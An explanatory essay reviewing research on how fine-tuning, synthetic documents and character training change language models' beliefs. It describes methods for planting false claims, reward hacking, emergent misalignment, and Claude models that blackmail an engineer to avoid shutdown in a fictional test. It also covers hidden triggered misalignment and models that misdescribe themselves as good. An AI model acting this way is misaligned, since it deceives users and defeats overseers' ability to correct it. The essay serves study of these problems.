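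### Three tests and a cake

One of the claims was that cakes bake at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of the usual 350°F (about 175°C). A model that has only memorised this sentence will repeat it when asked, so Slocum and colleagues looked for other signs of belief.

They tested generality, meaning whether the model uses the claim when nobody has mentioned it. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, or to describe the heat safety rules in a commercial bakery. They also asked for rough estimates several steps removed from the claim, such as what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false temperature or the true one, and unclear answers didn't count either way.

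The researchers tested robustness by challenging the claim in three ways. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They showed it a passage that agreed with the claim and asked what was wrong with the passage. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns.

Finally, they examined the model's internal representations. They trained a linear probe on ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to both answers to a question about baking temperature. The claim passed only if the probe labelled 450°F true and 350°F false. A model that acted as if the claim were true without believing it might pass the other tests and fail this one, because it would still represent 350°F as correct.

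### How to plant a claim

Their main method was synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model on many generated documents written as if the chosen claim were true. They began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting arguments and likely consequences. A language model then proposed kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, and wrote, criticised and revised the documents.

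This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, at a cost of roughly $80 per claim. Slocum and colleagues mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web documents and trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a Meta model that had already been post-trained, to predict the next token, as in pre-training. Each synthetic document opened with a marker that the model received as input but was not trained to predict. Without the marker and the web documents, the trained model tended to bring up the claim in conversations about other things.

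They compared SDF with prompting and mechanistic editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) and kept the most effective one. For mechanistic editing, they used AlphaEdit, which directly changes the weights linking a subject to an attribute, in this case cakes to 350°F.

The 24 claims fell into four grades of plausibility:

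- After the cutoff: false events from after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.
- Before the cutoff: false but conceivable events that contradict the training data, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
- Subtle: technical falsehoods that sound plausible, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
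- Egregious: claims that conflict with basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse-cube law.

### Which claims held up

| Test | Prompting | Mechanistic editing | SDF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses the claim in tasks and estimates | Usually, less so for egregious claims | Seldom | Usually, less so for egregious claims |
| Keeps the claim in a four-turn debate | Often gives it up | Seldom | Usually, apart from some egregious claims |
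| Keeps the claim after longer reasoning | Not tested | Not tested | Almost no effect |
| Ordinary truth probe reads the claim as true | Usually | Seldom | Usually, less so for egregious claims |
| Escapes a probe built to catch planted claims | No | No | Only the most plausible claims |

Mechanistic editing often taught the model one aspect of a claim without the rest. Prompting worked much better at first. A prompted model used the false claim in its work and even passed the ordinary truth probe, but it gave the claim up when someone argued with it, which suggests that its underlying belief had not changed. Only SDF did well on all three kinds of test. Its effects also carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although every document was in English.

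The results for events after the cutoff are weaker evidence than those for subtle claims and for events before the cutoff. Slocum and colleagues had picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the untrained model already considered the false version likely, in which the event never happened. With the subtle claims and the earlier events, the training had to overcome what the model already believed.

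To test longer reasoning, Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model. They encouraged it to look for contradictions and let it reason for up to 1,200 tokens. It reversed its initial position in at most 10% of cases. In one transcript, it acknowledged that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. This may show conviction, but Slocum and colleagues suggest it could instead be because training has never rewarded models for questioning their beliefs. Longer reasoning is a weak test of belief if the model doesn't use it to reconsider.

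The probe in the last row of the table was a stricter check. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 unplanted facts. For each of these 60 topics, they trained a probe to separate true from false on the other 59 and then tested it on that one. The probe caught most of the false claims but missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. So the model usually represented a planted falsehood somewhat differently from a truth, but that need not mean it disbelieved the falsehood. The probe seemed to respond partly to how ordinary a statement was, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

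Slocum and colleagues tested whether SDF models were only pretending to believe a claim. They compared an SDF model with one instructed to pretend that the claim was true, in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. On subtle claims and events before the cutoff, the model told to pretend went along with the falsehood much less often, while the SDF model mostly stuck to it. This result is hard to explain if SDF only teaches a model to pretend.

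### Why inverse-cube gravity stays brittle

Gravity weakens with the square of distance, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Under an inverse-cube law it would fall to an eighth. After SDF, Llama used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, and the law affected its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. But when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, the model identified the law as false.

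The likely reason is that much of what the model knows depends on the true law. Planets could not keep stable orbits under an inverse-cube force, so the claim conflicts with much of what the model has read about the solar system, satellites and space travel. To make the claim fit, SDF would have to change all of this or explain each conflict. In AGM theory, the inverse-square law is one of the last beliefs an agent should give up, because doing so would mean giving up many others. Twenty million tokens of invented documents may not be enough to make the model give it up.

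Slocum and colleagues' measurements fit this account. On most tests, the probability that the original model gave to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in success between claims. Egregious claims also needed more documents, and more varied ones. With the amount of training held fixed, using 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000 reduced agreement with one egregious claim from 80% to 50%, while agreement with more plausible claims hardly fell.

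If a belief has to guide answers across many situations, a model that applies the inverse-cube law in one setting and rejects it in another does not quite believe either law. SDF seems to have added a second, conflicting body of information, and the wording of the question determined which one the model used.

### A change of belief without evidence

Belief revision requires evidence, and it is doubtful that SDF works by supplying it. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents so that the claims came from well-known institutions, invented ones or no identifiable source, but this made no clear difference to what the model came to believe. They also began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in egregious claims but had little effect on the others, even though the model easily recognised the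 documents as false when asked about them directly. A reader weighing the documents as testimony would have taken the notice into account.

It is also unclear how many of a claim's consequences the models worked out themselves, because the description the documents were based on already included some of them. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on paraphrases of the description, it did about as well on direct questions as a model trained on varied documents, but much worse on indirect ones. Some of the apparent inference may therefore come from documents that had already applied the claim in many settings.

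Evidence within a conversation can still change an SDF model's answers. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, agreement with the planted claim fell substantially. But search results that supported a falsehood swayed the original model just as easily, so the SDF model may only be following whatever a search returns rather than weighing the evidence.

### A belief that did not guide later learning

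*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) added a demanding test of whether a planted belief affects what a model learns next. It studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the tests instead of solving the problem. A model that learns to do this may begin to misbehave in unrelated ways, which is known as emergent misalignment. Telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable in that setting can largely prevent the wider misbehaviour. One might expect the same effect if the model already believed that reward hacking was acceptable.

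Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model seemed to accept this idea: it defended it in debate, applied it to related questions and judged its own hacks more favourably than before. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to hack. Its misalignment scores, averaged over ten measures, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs. A model that had never seen the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36, so the planted belief had, if anything, increased misalignment.

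SDF did affect later learning when the documents linked ideas the model had not previously connected. Jose and Stastny trained another copy of the model on about 19,000 documents in which models that hack prefer to judge actions by their consequences. After this copy learned to hack, it appealed to consequences much more often when answering moral questions. They conclude that SDF can add a new association but does not easily override an existing one. The inverse-cube gravity example roughly supports the same conclusion.

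The experiment is limited as evidence about factual belief because whether hacking is acceptable is partly a question of values, and because Jose and Stastny tested only the model's behaviour, not its internal representations. They also suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing link between hacking and misconduct. Still, a model can pass many behavioural tests of belief and then learn from new experience as if it had never held the belief.

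### Believing whatever the prompt states

SDF requires a separate training run for every set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe any claim placed between two tags in its prompt. They trained Qwen3 8B on documents about many false claims, with the relevant claim in tags before each document, and then tested it on claims it had never seen. They counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the claim and did not cite the prompt as its source, because people don't usually cite their instructions when they state a fact they believe, such as that Paris is in France.

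On simple questions, this rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. On questions about consequences or rough estimates, the model came close to versions trained with SDF on the particular claim, except for events after the training cutoff.

The model trained to treat tagged text as true did less well under pushback. A user asked about the claim, then asked whether the model was sure, and finally told it that authoritative references stated the opposite. The model kept affirming the claim more often than the original model with the same prompt, but less often than the SDF versions. This is probably because SDF puts the claim in the weights, whereas here the weights contain only a general habit of treating tagged text as true, and the claim is in the context. Without the tag, the model's answers showed no more belief in the false claim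 than the original model's did. A rebuttal therefore competes with another piece of text, and what the model learned in pre-training supports the rebuttal.

Sutradhar and Roger also found that the model sometimes treated the claim as an instruction, citing "the provided facts" before using it. This was more common in a larger model, Qwen3.6 27B, which acted on about 90% of the claims but in at most 20% of cases did so without citing the prompt.

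The internal evidence was more favourable. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These appeared often when the original model processed a false claim in the tags, but in the trained model they appeared about as rarely as when a model recalled a true fact. That counts against the idea that the trained model was privately rejecting the claim, but it can't show how firmly the model believed it.

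Ordinary SDF made models much worse at distinguishing real people, places and things from invented ones, while the model trained with tags kept most of this ability. SDF may therefore succeed partly by making models more credulous in general.

### The step from documents to conversations

This evidence shows that a model's beliefs can still change after its developers have finished training it, but not that the developers' own post-training methods change them. SDF uses the pre-training objective on documents that resemble pre-training data and together repeat a claim thousands of times. Ordinary post-training mostly uses conversations, ratings and checked answers, and rarely aims to convince a model of a particular fact.

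Slocum and colleagues partly closed this gap by replacing the documents with conversations in which the assistant asserted the false claim. When the model learned to predict both the user's messages and the assistant's replies, the conversations worked as well as documents. When it learned to predict only the replies, as is standard in supervised fine-tuning, the effect was weaker. Training on conversations also instilled false claims effectively in OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The format of post-training therefore doesn't prevent it from changing a belief, at least if the replies keep asserting the claim.

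Training can fail to change a model's beliefs, though, if the model treats it as pretence. In another version of the experiment, each training conversation opened with an instruction that identified the claims as false and told the model to pretend they were true. The model learned to give the false answers, but it no longer showed any belief in them once Slocum and colleagues removed the instruction. They suspect that the training had changed only the part of the model that handles role-play. If a model treats some of its post-training as role-play too, that training could change its assertions without changing its beliefs.

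*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) compares conversations and documents more directly. Training on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative opinions affected the models' results on a later task that measured gender bias. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis changed the attitudes the models expressed on closely related questions, but not their behaviour on later tasks. This conflicts with Slocum and colleagues' finding that SDF affects practical tasks, perhaps because a view about factory farming leaves more room for interpretation than a claim about oven temperature. Training on conversations may change behaviour more widely than their resemblance to a script would suggest.

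### Reactions to a late bus

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a method much closer to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Developers often give a model a character by training it on examples of how that character talks. The paper tests whether such examples also teach the beliefs that would lead someone to talk that way.

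Wu and colleagues drew on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory, which underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. In this theory, a few core beliefs about oneself influence what a person notices, how they explain events and how they react to them. Wu and colleagues chose six such beliefs, in three pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. For each belief they collected 343 short first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The situations were the same for all six beliefs, and the reactions almost never named the belief. They then trained ten models, ranging from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on one belief at a time.

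To measure the effect, they used a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each of its 96 items describes a situation and offers six replies, one for each belief. Wu and colleagues took the model's choice to be the reply r with the highest average log-probability per token:

score(r) = (1/|r|) Σ log p(rₜ | situation, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)

where |r| is the number of tokens in the reply. The training had covered only immediate thoughts. The main results come from five other levels of Beck's theory: statements of the core belief, rules for living, ways of coping, what the model notices or remembers, and how it explains events. With six replies, the trained belief would be chosen about 17% of the time on average without training. After training, the share rose by 14 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model, and it rose at every one of the five levels in all ten models.

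Wu and colleagues tested the main alternative explanations. Training on emotionally neutral replies to the same situations did not reproduce the pattern. The trained belief received between 46% and 52% of the choices among the three beliefs of its tone, whereas a general shift towards gloomy or cheerful language would have raised all three equally and given it a third. A statistical model that used only tone explained 30% of the variation in a language model it had not been fitted to, and one that also included the trained belief explained 40%. The effect of the trained belief also remained in nine of the ten language models after the researchers controlled for how closely each reply resembled the training text. The exception among the beliefs was "unlovable", which raised the choice of "worthless" more than the choice of "unlovable" itself.

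### Saying "I don't know" about things it knows

The questionnaire measures what a model is inclined to say about itself, so its results could still reflect a style of talking. Factual questions with "I don't know" among the options gave stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues had predicted that this option would separate the "incapable" models from the "capable" ones, and the incapable versions gave it a probability 7 to 16 percentage points higher than the capable ones did. On questions that both versions answered correctly when the option was missing, the incapable one chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often. Both versions knew about the same number of answers, and "I don't know" occurred in only 4 of the 343 training reactions.

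Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematics models also learned to say "I don't know" about problems they could solve, but their reward encouraged that answer directly, and here nothing did. The training changed how the model described itself, and it then withheld knowledge it still had. If the model did come to believe it was incapable, then a change in one belief produced a gap between its other beliefs and its assertions.

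The effect also persisted outside the role used in training, in which the model was told to be an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. With no instructions, or with the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, the shift was 44% to 88% as large as it was in that role.

This shift may not amount to a belief. Some replies had become more probable whatever the situation. When Wu and colleagues subtracted each reply's score after the neutral prompt "Say something", the shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. Across 17 behavioural measures, only two of their predictions held clearly in every set of models: the one about "I don't know", and one that models trained to think themselves worthless would state a need of their own less often. Describing the character in the prompt also reproduced most of the behavioural effects, so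 some of them may come from playing a role. Wu and colleagues did not test how the models responded to contrary evidence, where prompted beliefs had failed in Slocum and colleagues' tests.

This result shows that a few hundred replies, in the format of ordinary fine-tuning, can produce something belief-like that the training data never stated. The conversational format strengthened the effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was 22 points when the reactions were the model's own replies, and half that when the same sentences appeared as examples on a therapy worksheet. But the models had no settled view of their own worth to begin with, so the training gave them a new view more than it overturned an existing one. The result is still far from showing that fine-tuning for helpfulness changes what a model takes to be true about the world.

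### Side effects of safety training

Evidence from models trained in the usual way is more directly relevant. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (July 2026) examined three such models, one from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Google's Gemma 2 family. Developers often train models not to claim to be conscious, and Kim and colleagues asked whether this training also affects what models say about other minds.

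They removed from each model's activations the direction associated with refusing harmful requests, then asked the model to rate from 0 to 10 how much of a mind various things have. The results below are averages over the three models. The human figures come from a survey of 500 people in the United States.

| Subject of the rating | Normal model | Refusal direction removed | Human average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
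| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | Not asked |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 1.86 |
| Natural things other than animals | 2.26 | 4.33 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 6.25 |

Ratings for humans rose only from 7.00 to 7.57, which could be chance. Belief in God rose from 4.58 to 4.81 on a six-point scale, and the average score on 13 questions about ghosts, spirits and similar beings rose from 1.20 to 1.63. The models' ability to work out what people in stories think and know did not change significantly. When Kim and colleagues instead pushed the activations in a direction associated with claiming to be conscious, the same ratings rose further, and self-ratings reached 7.04.

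They conclude that safety training suppresses benign beliefs about animals and nature along with claims about the model's own mind. This fits the normal models' ratings for animals, which were well below the human average. But their ratings for chatbots, technology and the rest of nature were already close to the human average. Removing the refusal direction pushed those ratings far above it, so "restoring human beliefs" is an odd description of that change.

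The comparison also has a problem as evidence that training changes beliefs, because removing a model's refusal direction does not restore the model as it was before safety training. If removing one direction is enough to bring the higher ratings back, the training may have left the underlying view in place and only stopped the model from voicing it, which would support the opposite view. Kim and colleagues did compare Llama 3 8B before and after post-training, and found that the angle between the directions for attributing minds and for refusing harmful requests had grown from 100° to 110°. A similar comparison for questions about physical properties, such as durability, showed no significant change. Post-training had therefore reorganised something specific to minds, but the change of angle doesn't show which statements the model now represents as true. The researchers also have not tested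 whether a model rates animals lower because it denies its own consciousness.

The effects of preference optimisation and reinforcement learning are even harder to assess. Kim and colleagues studied models that had been through their developers' whole post-training process, so their comparison can't separate the effect of each stage. Sutradhar and Roger tried reinforcement learning on the model that believed tagged claims, rewarding it for acting as if a claim were true without mentioning where the claim came from. Its measured rate of belief rose, but they warn that it may only have learned to stop mentioning the tag. Raters who reward a model for sounding convinced face the same problem, because it can sound convinced whether or not it believes the claim.

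## The view that post-training selects a character with its own beliefs

Both views so far treat a model as a single believer. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a different view, which they have found useful for predicting how Anthropic's Claude models and other AI assistants behave. To predict a novel or an online argument, a model has to keep track of what each person in the text knows and wants, so it learns to play a huge range of characters during pre-training. Post-training refines one of these, the Assistant, and makes it the character that users normally talk to. Marks and colleagues say that others, including Shanahan, had the idea earlier.

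On this account, the model is something like an author, and the Assistant is a character in the author's story. Marks and colleagues hesitate to attribute beliefs to the model, but they freely attribute them to the Assistant, as a reader would to a character in a novel. A false statement can then reflect the character's mistake or the author's. If a character says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have meant the character to be wrong, or may not know that this is false.

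In one of their examples, whether a model believes its own denial depends on which character is answering. Suppose a pre-trained model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob, whose denial is sincere, whenever the Games come up. Either way, the model might give the same answers, and it would have the results of the Games somewhere in its weights.

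Post-training could therefore change what the Assistant believes simply by changing who the Assistant is.

### Insecure code, requested and unrequested

The main evidence comes from emergent misalignment, which can have causes other than reward hacking. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned models to answer ordinary programming requests with code that had security holes. The models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would answer an ordinary request with insecure code. They reason that someone who inserts a vulnerability into a stranger's program is unlikely to be a competent and ethical assistant, so training on such replies makes the Assistant more like a malicious person.

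In its simplest form, this is Bayesian updating. If c is a character, x a request and y the reply in the training data, then

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) · P(c)

Some invented numbers show how quickly this can work. Suppose the model starts with a weight of 99% on the Assistant being an honest expert and 1% on its being a saboteur. Given an ordinary coding request, the expert leaves a serious security hole 1% of the time and the saboteur 50% of the time. One insecure reply raises the saboteur's weight to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user instead asks for insecure code, both would supply it, so P(y | x, c) is the same for both and the saboteur's weight stays at 1% however many examples follow.

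When researchers rewrite the training prompts to request insecure code, a technique called inoculation prompting, the model learns from the same code but doesn't become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

A character can also come with factual beliefs. Models fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, which was true for part of the nineteenth century. The fine-tuning data contained no evidence about the number of states. On this account, fine-tuning led the models to place the Assistant in the nineteenth century and answer as someone of that time would.

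Some evidence also comes from the internals of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Researchers found a feature that they could use to strengthen or suppress emergent misalignment, and the same feature activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. This suggests that the fine-tuning drew on a kind of character the model had already learned.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a result that the simplest version of this theory does not easily explain. Models trained on insecure code with an educational excuse showed no broad misalignment by default, though they still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without the excuse. But a one-line system prompt about teaching a cybersecurity class brought some of the misalignment back, and the same prompt had no such effect on the original model. If the excuse had made the code uninformative about character,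 the prompt should not have had this effect on the trained models either. Training seems instead to have given them a worse character that appears in one context.

The idea that fine-tuning selects a single stock villain is probably too simple as well. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that datasets of bad medical, sports and financial advice clustered together, well away from insecure code, which suggests that different datasets produce different effects. Marks and colleagues themselves think it is too strong to treat fine-tuning only as updating on evidence about a character.

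### Darwin and the aether

If a model's beliefs depend on its character, a model playing Charles Darwin might represent Darwin's errors as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* with 15 characters, ten historical figures and five generic people of a particular era. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as that an invisible aether carries light waves. They wrote another 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have rejected the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. Because both sets are false, any difference between them should come from the character.

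They gave Llama 3.3 70B each character in four ways: a system prompt, up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the context, supervised fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers, and Open Character Training. Open Character Training first trains the model to match a written description of the character's voice and worldview, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. For comparison, they also made an emergently misaligned version of the same model.

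To measure belief, they rescaled linear probes so that ordinary false statements scored 0 on average and ordinary true ones scored 1, then measured how far the character's errors had moved on this scale. They also wrote a false claim into the model's side of the conversation and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They then asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

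| Training | False claims tested | Shift towards "true" | Stands by the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | Errors of the character's era | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | Errors of the character's era | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | Mostly harmful or charged claims | 0.28 (claims about historical atrocities) | 56% | 82% |

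The fine-tuned characters were convincing on the surface, giving their own name, birthplace and other personal details in 98% of answers. But they mostly dropped their era's errors under mild pressure. In Sturgeon and colleagues' example, Darwin asserts that the aether exists, then backs down when challenged, saying he is not a physicist. The real Darwin might have been just as modest, so the retraction alone is weak evidence of what the model believes. The probe results are consistent with the retractions, though, and the two measures are related. The model defended about 7% of claims with probe scores one standard deviation below the mean and 27% of those with scores one standard deviation above it.

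So ordinary role-play mostly changed what the model said. Open Character Training went further, and models trained this way also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. The 0.12 figure is the least certain in the table because the paper also reports it as a comparison between the two kinds of falsehood at an earlier layer. At the later layer used for emergent misalignment, that comparison was 0.20.

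Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play picks out a character the model already contains, whereas emergent misalignment changes its worldview. This difference is hard to explain with the persona selection model, which treats both as the selection of a character. It might still account for the difference if the fine-tuned Darwin is a part played by the Assistant, while emergent misalignment changes the Assistant itself, but the experiment can't confirm this.

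It also compared different sorts of claim. Some of the misaligned model's statements were partly moral judgements, such as that Pol Pot's evacuation of Cambodia's cities was a reasonable decision with no harmful consequences. Neutral factual statements hardly shifted, so the misaligned model had probably kept most of its ordinary knowledge. A shift of 0.28 is only a little over a quarter of the distance from false to true.

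### Models that call themselves harmful

A new character should also have new beliefs about itself. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then tried to realign the same models by training them on correct answers or secure code.

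At each stage the models rated themselves on six scales, such as good or evil and honest or dishonest. The researchers asked for these ratings in four ways. In one, the model answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a trait. None of the prompts included examples of the models' own behaviour. On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the average self-rating rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the bad training, then fell to 0.19 after the good training. Across 15 models, self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the harmfulness of the models' actual answers.

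An average of 0.53 is close to what random choices would produce, so many of these models did not confidently take on a villainous character. But when asked what they would prefer to do in hypothetical situations, the trivia models chose the harmful option 92% of the time.

The return journey is more interesting. After realignment, the trivia models' self-ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.14 and their harmful preferences from 0.92 to 0.09. The harmfulness of their answers fell only from 0.71 to 0.43, with most of the remaining harm coming from the two smaller models. They had gone back to describing themselves as good while still often behaving badly. (The harmfulness score keeps the worst of ten answers to each provocative prompt, so it measures what a model can be led to do more than what it usually does.)

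These results fit a change of character, since a villain in a story would probably call itself one. They are weaker evidence that a model can look inward and report what it finds. The realignment may have been less complete than even the behaviour suggests, because *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment so that it appears only when the context contains certain triggers.

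### Teaching reasons as well as responses

If a model learns from training examples what kind of character the Assistant is, it should learn more from examples that include the Assistant's reasons than from examples that show only its behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They started from a fictional scenario in which Claude 4 models, like other companies' models, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

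They think the main cause was that safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat. When the model had to act on its own with tools, it fell back on what pre-training had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories. In one related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. When the training responses also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues produced these responses by adding instructions about values to the prompt, then removed the instructions before training. Misbehaviour fell further when the training prompts included an instruction to be ruthless but the responses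 were well behaved. The persona selection model would predict this, because someone who behaves well when told to be ruthless is probably good.

In the most efficient training set, users faced ethical dilemmas and asked the assistant for advice, but the assistant faced none itself. Three million tokens of this advice did as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The misbehaviour rate was about 1% with this step and 19% without it. Since rewriting can improve an answer in many ways, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

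Kutasov and colleagues also used SDF, with documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the documents was about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, had found much less. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well in fictional dilemmas. It trained a second copy on documents about AIs that choose badly, and gave a third neither set. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

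On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy trained on examples of well-behaved AIs scored highest and the copy trained on bad examples scored lowest, as expected. In more realistic chat tests, the other two copies mostly scored about the same as each other, and as well as or better than the one trained on bad examples. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three did not differ significantly overall. On one chat benchmark, the copy trained on bad examples behaved better than the copy trained on good ones, which is the opposite of what a simple version of the persona selection model would predict. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made alignment more salient, so that the model learned good behaviour more readily from later training.

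The two results conflict less than they seem to. Both companies tested for blackmail, and there the results roughly agree, because it was one of the few tests on which OpenAI's good documents worked better than its bad ones. The companies also tested persistence under different conditions. Anthropic's later reinforcement learning was aimed at harmlessness, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to technical questions. Anthropic's result therefore shows that the effects of good documents and safety training can add up, but leaves open whether the documents' effect would survive long training aimed at something else.

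A later assessment from Anthropic is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey is one of the three people who set out the persona selection model, so this is not a hostile judgement. It draws on seven more months of work with newer models, though it is not an experiment. It suggests that the carefully prepared advice data shows what character training can achieve at its best, and that most such training does less.

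### Belief or performance

The main objection to this view is that a character's beliefs may be only things the model says in that role, while its underlying knowledge stays the same. The fine-tuned Darwin fits this description, and so does Du and colleagues' finding that ordinary post-training barely changes the truth direction. If the objection is right, attributing beliefs to the Assistant helps us predict what the model will say in conversation, but little else.

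Marks and colleagues allow for this. They describe a range of possibilities, from a model with alien goals of its own that uses the Assistant as a mask, to one that has no goals and runs the Assistant much as an operating system runs a program. The objection about belief requires only that the model has knowledge the character doesn't use, whether or not there is a hidden agent.

Both sides expect that knowledge to be in the weights, so finding it there can't settle the matter. It is more useful to ask the model the same question as the Assistant, as another character, and as plain text to continue outside a conversation. If a trained falsehood turns up in all three, the training has changed something that the characters share. If it turns up only in the Assistant's answers, it may be the Assistant's belief or a performance. To tell which, we can check whether the Assistant's answers reveal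 the original knowledge when nobody has raised the subject. If Alice is lying, for example, she might name the champions of 2024 as favourites for the next Olympics, whereas Bob would name athletes who were already known by 2020. If the answers never revealed that knowledge, in any task and at any stakes, it would be hard to say what made the denial a performance.

There is already some evidence from outside the conversation. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user promises to toss a coin and set a pleasant task for heads or a repugnant one for tails. The text stopped just before the result, so the model was continuing the user's words and not speaking as the Assistant. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of the test, the pre-trained model it came from typically gave the two outcomes nearly equal probabilities. The Assistant's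 preferences evidently affected text outside its own turns, but a similar test of factual beliefs would be more relevant here.

Another result suggests that a model can learn what a character believes without fully taking on the character. After the constitution training, Kutasov and colleagues' models answered "what do you think" differently from "what does Claude think". The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a released model.

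Believing that one wants something is different from wanting it. SDF might convince a model that it hates lying, and the model could sincerely report this and still lie. People's beliefs about what they want mostly follow from what they do want, although a flattering belief may become true if someone holds it for long enough. If models work the same way, giving them favourable beliefs about themselves could gradually improve their conduct.

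Beliefs about a character can affect behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to be Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. But anyone who had checked only how the smaller GPT-4.1 models described themselves would have concluded that they were repaired.

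## The case for a separate monitoring and control layer

The realigned GPT-4.1 models produced favourable descriptions of themselves but still often behaved badly, so asking a model about its own errors is not a reliable way to find them. Some researchers argue that AI systems should instead have a built-in component that does the job metacognition does in people, which is to find their own errors, because training a model on its outputs does not teach it to do this.

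### What training on outputs leaves out

Post-training rewards answers that match an example, please a rater or pass a check. It doesn't directly reward a model for noticing its mistakes. But a model that catches its mistakes will get more answers right, so training could still teach this skill indirectly.

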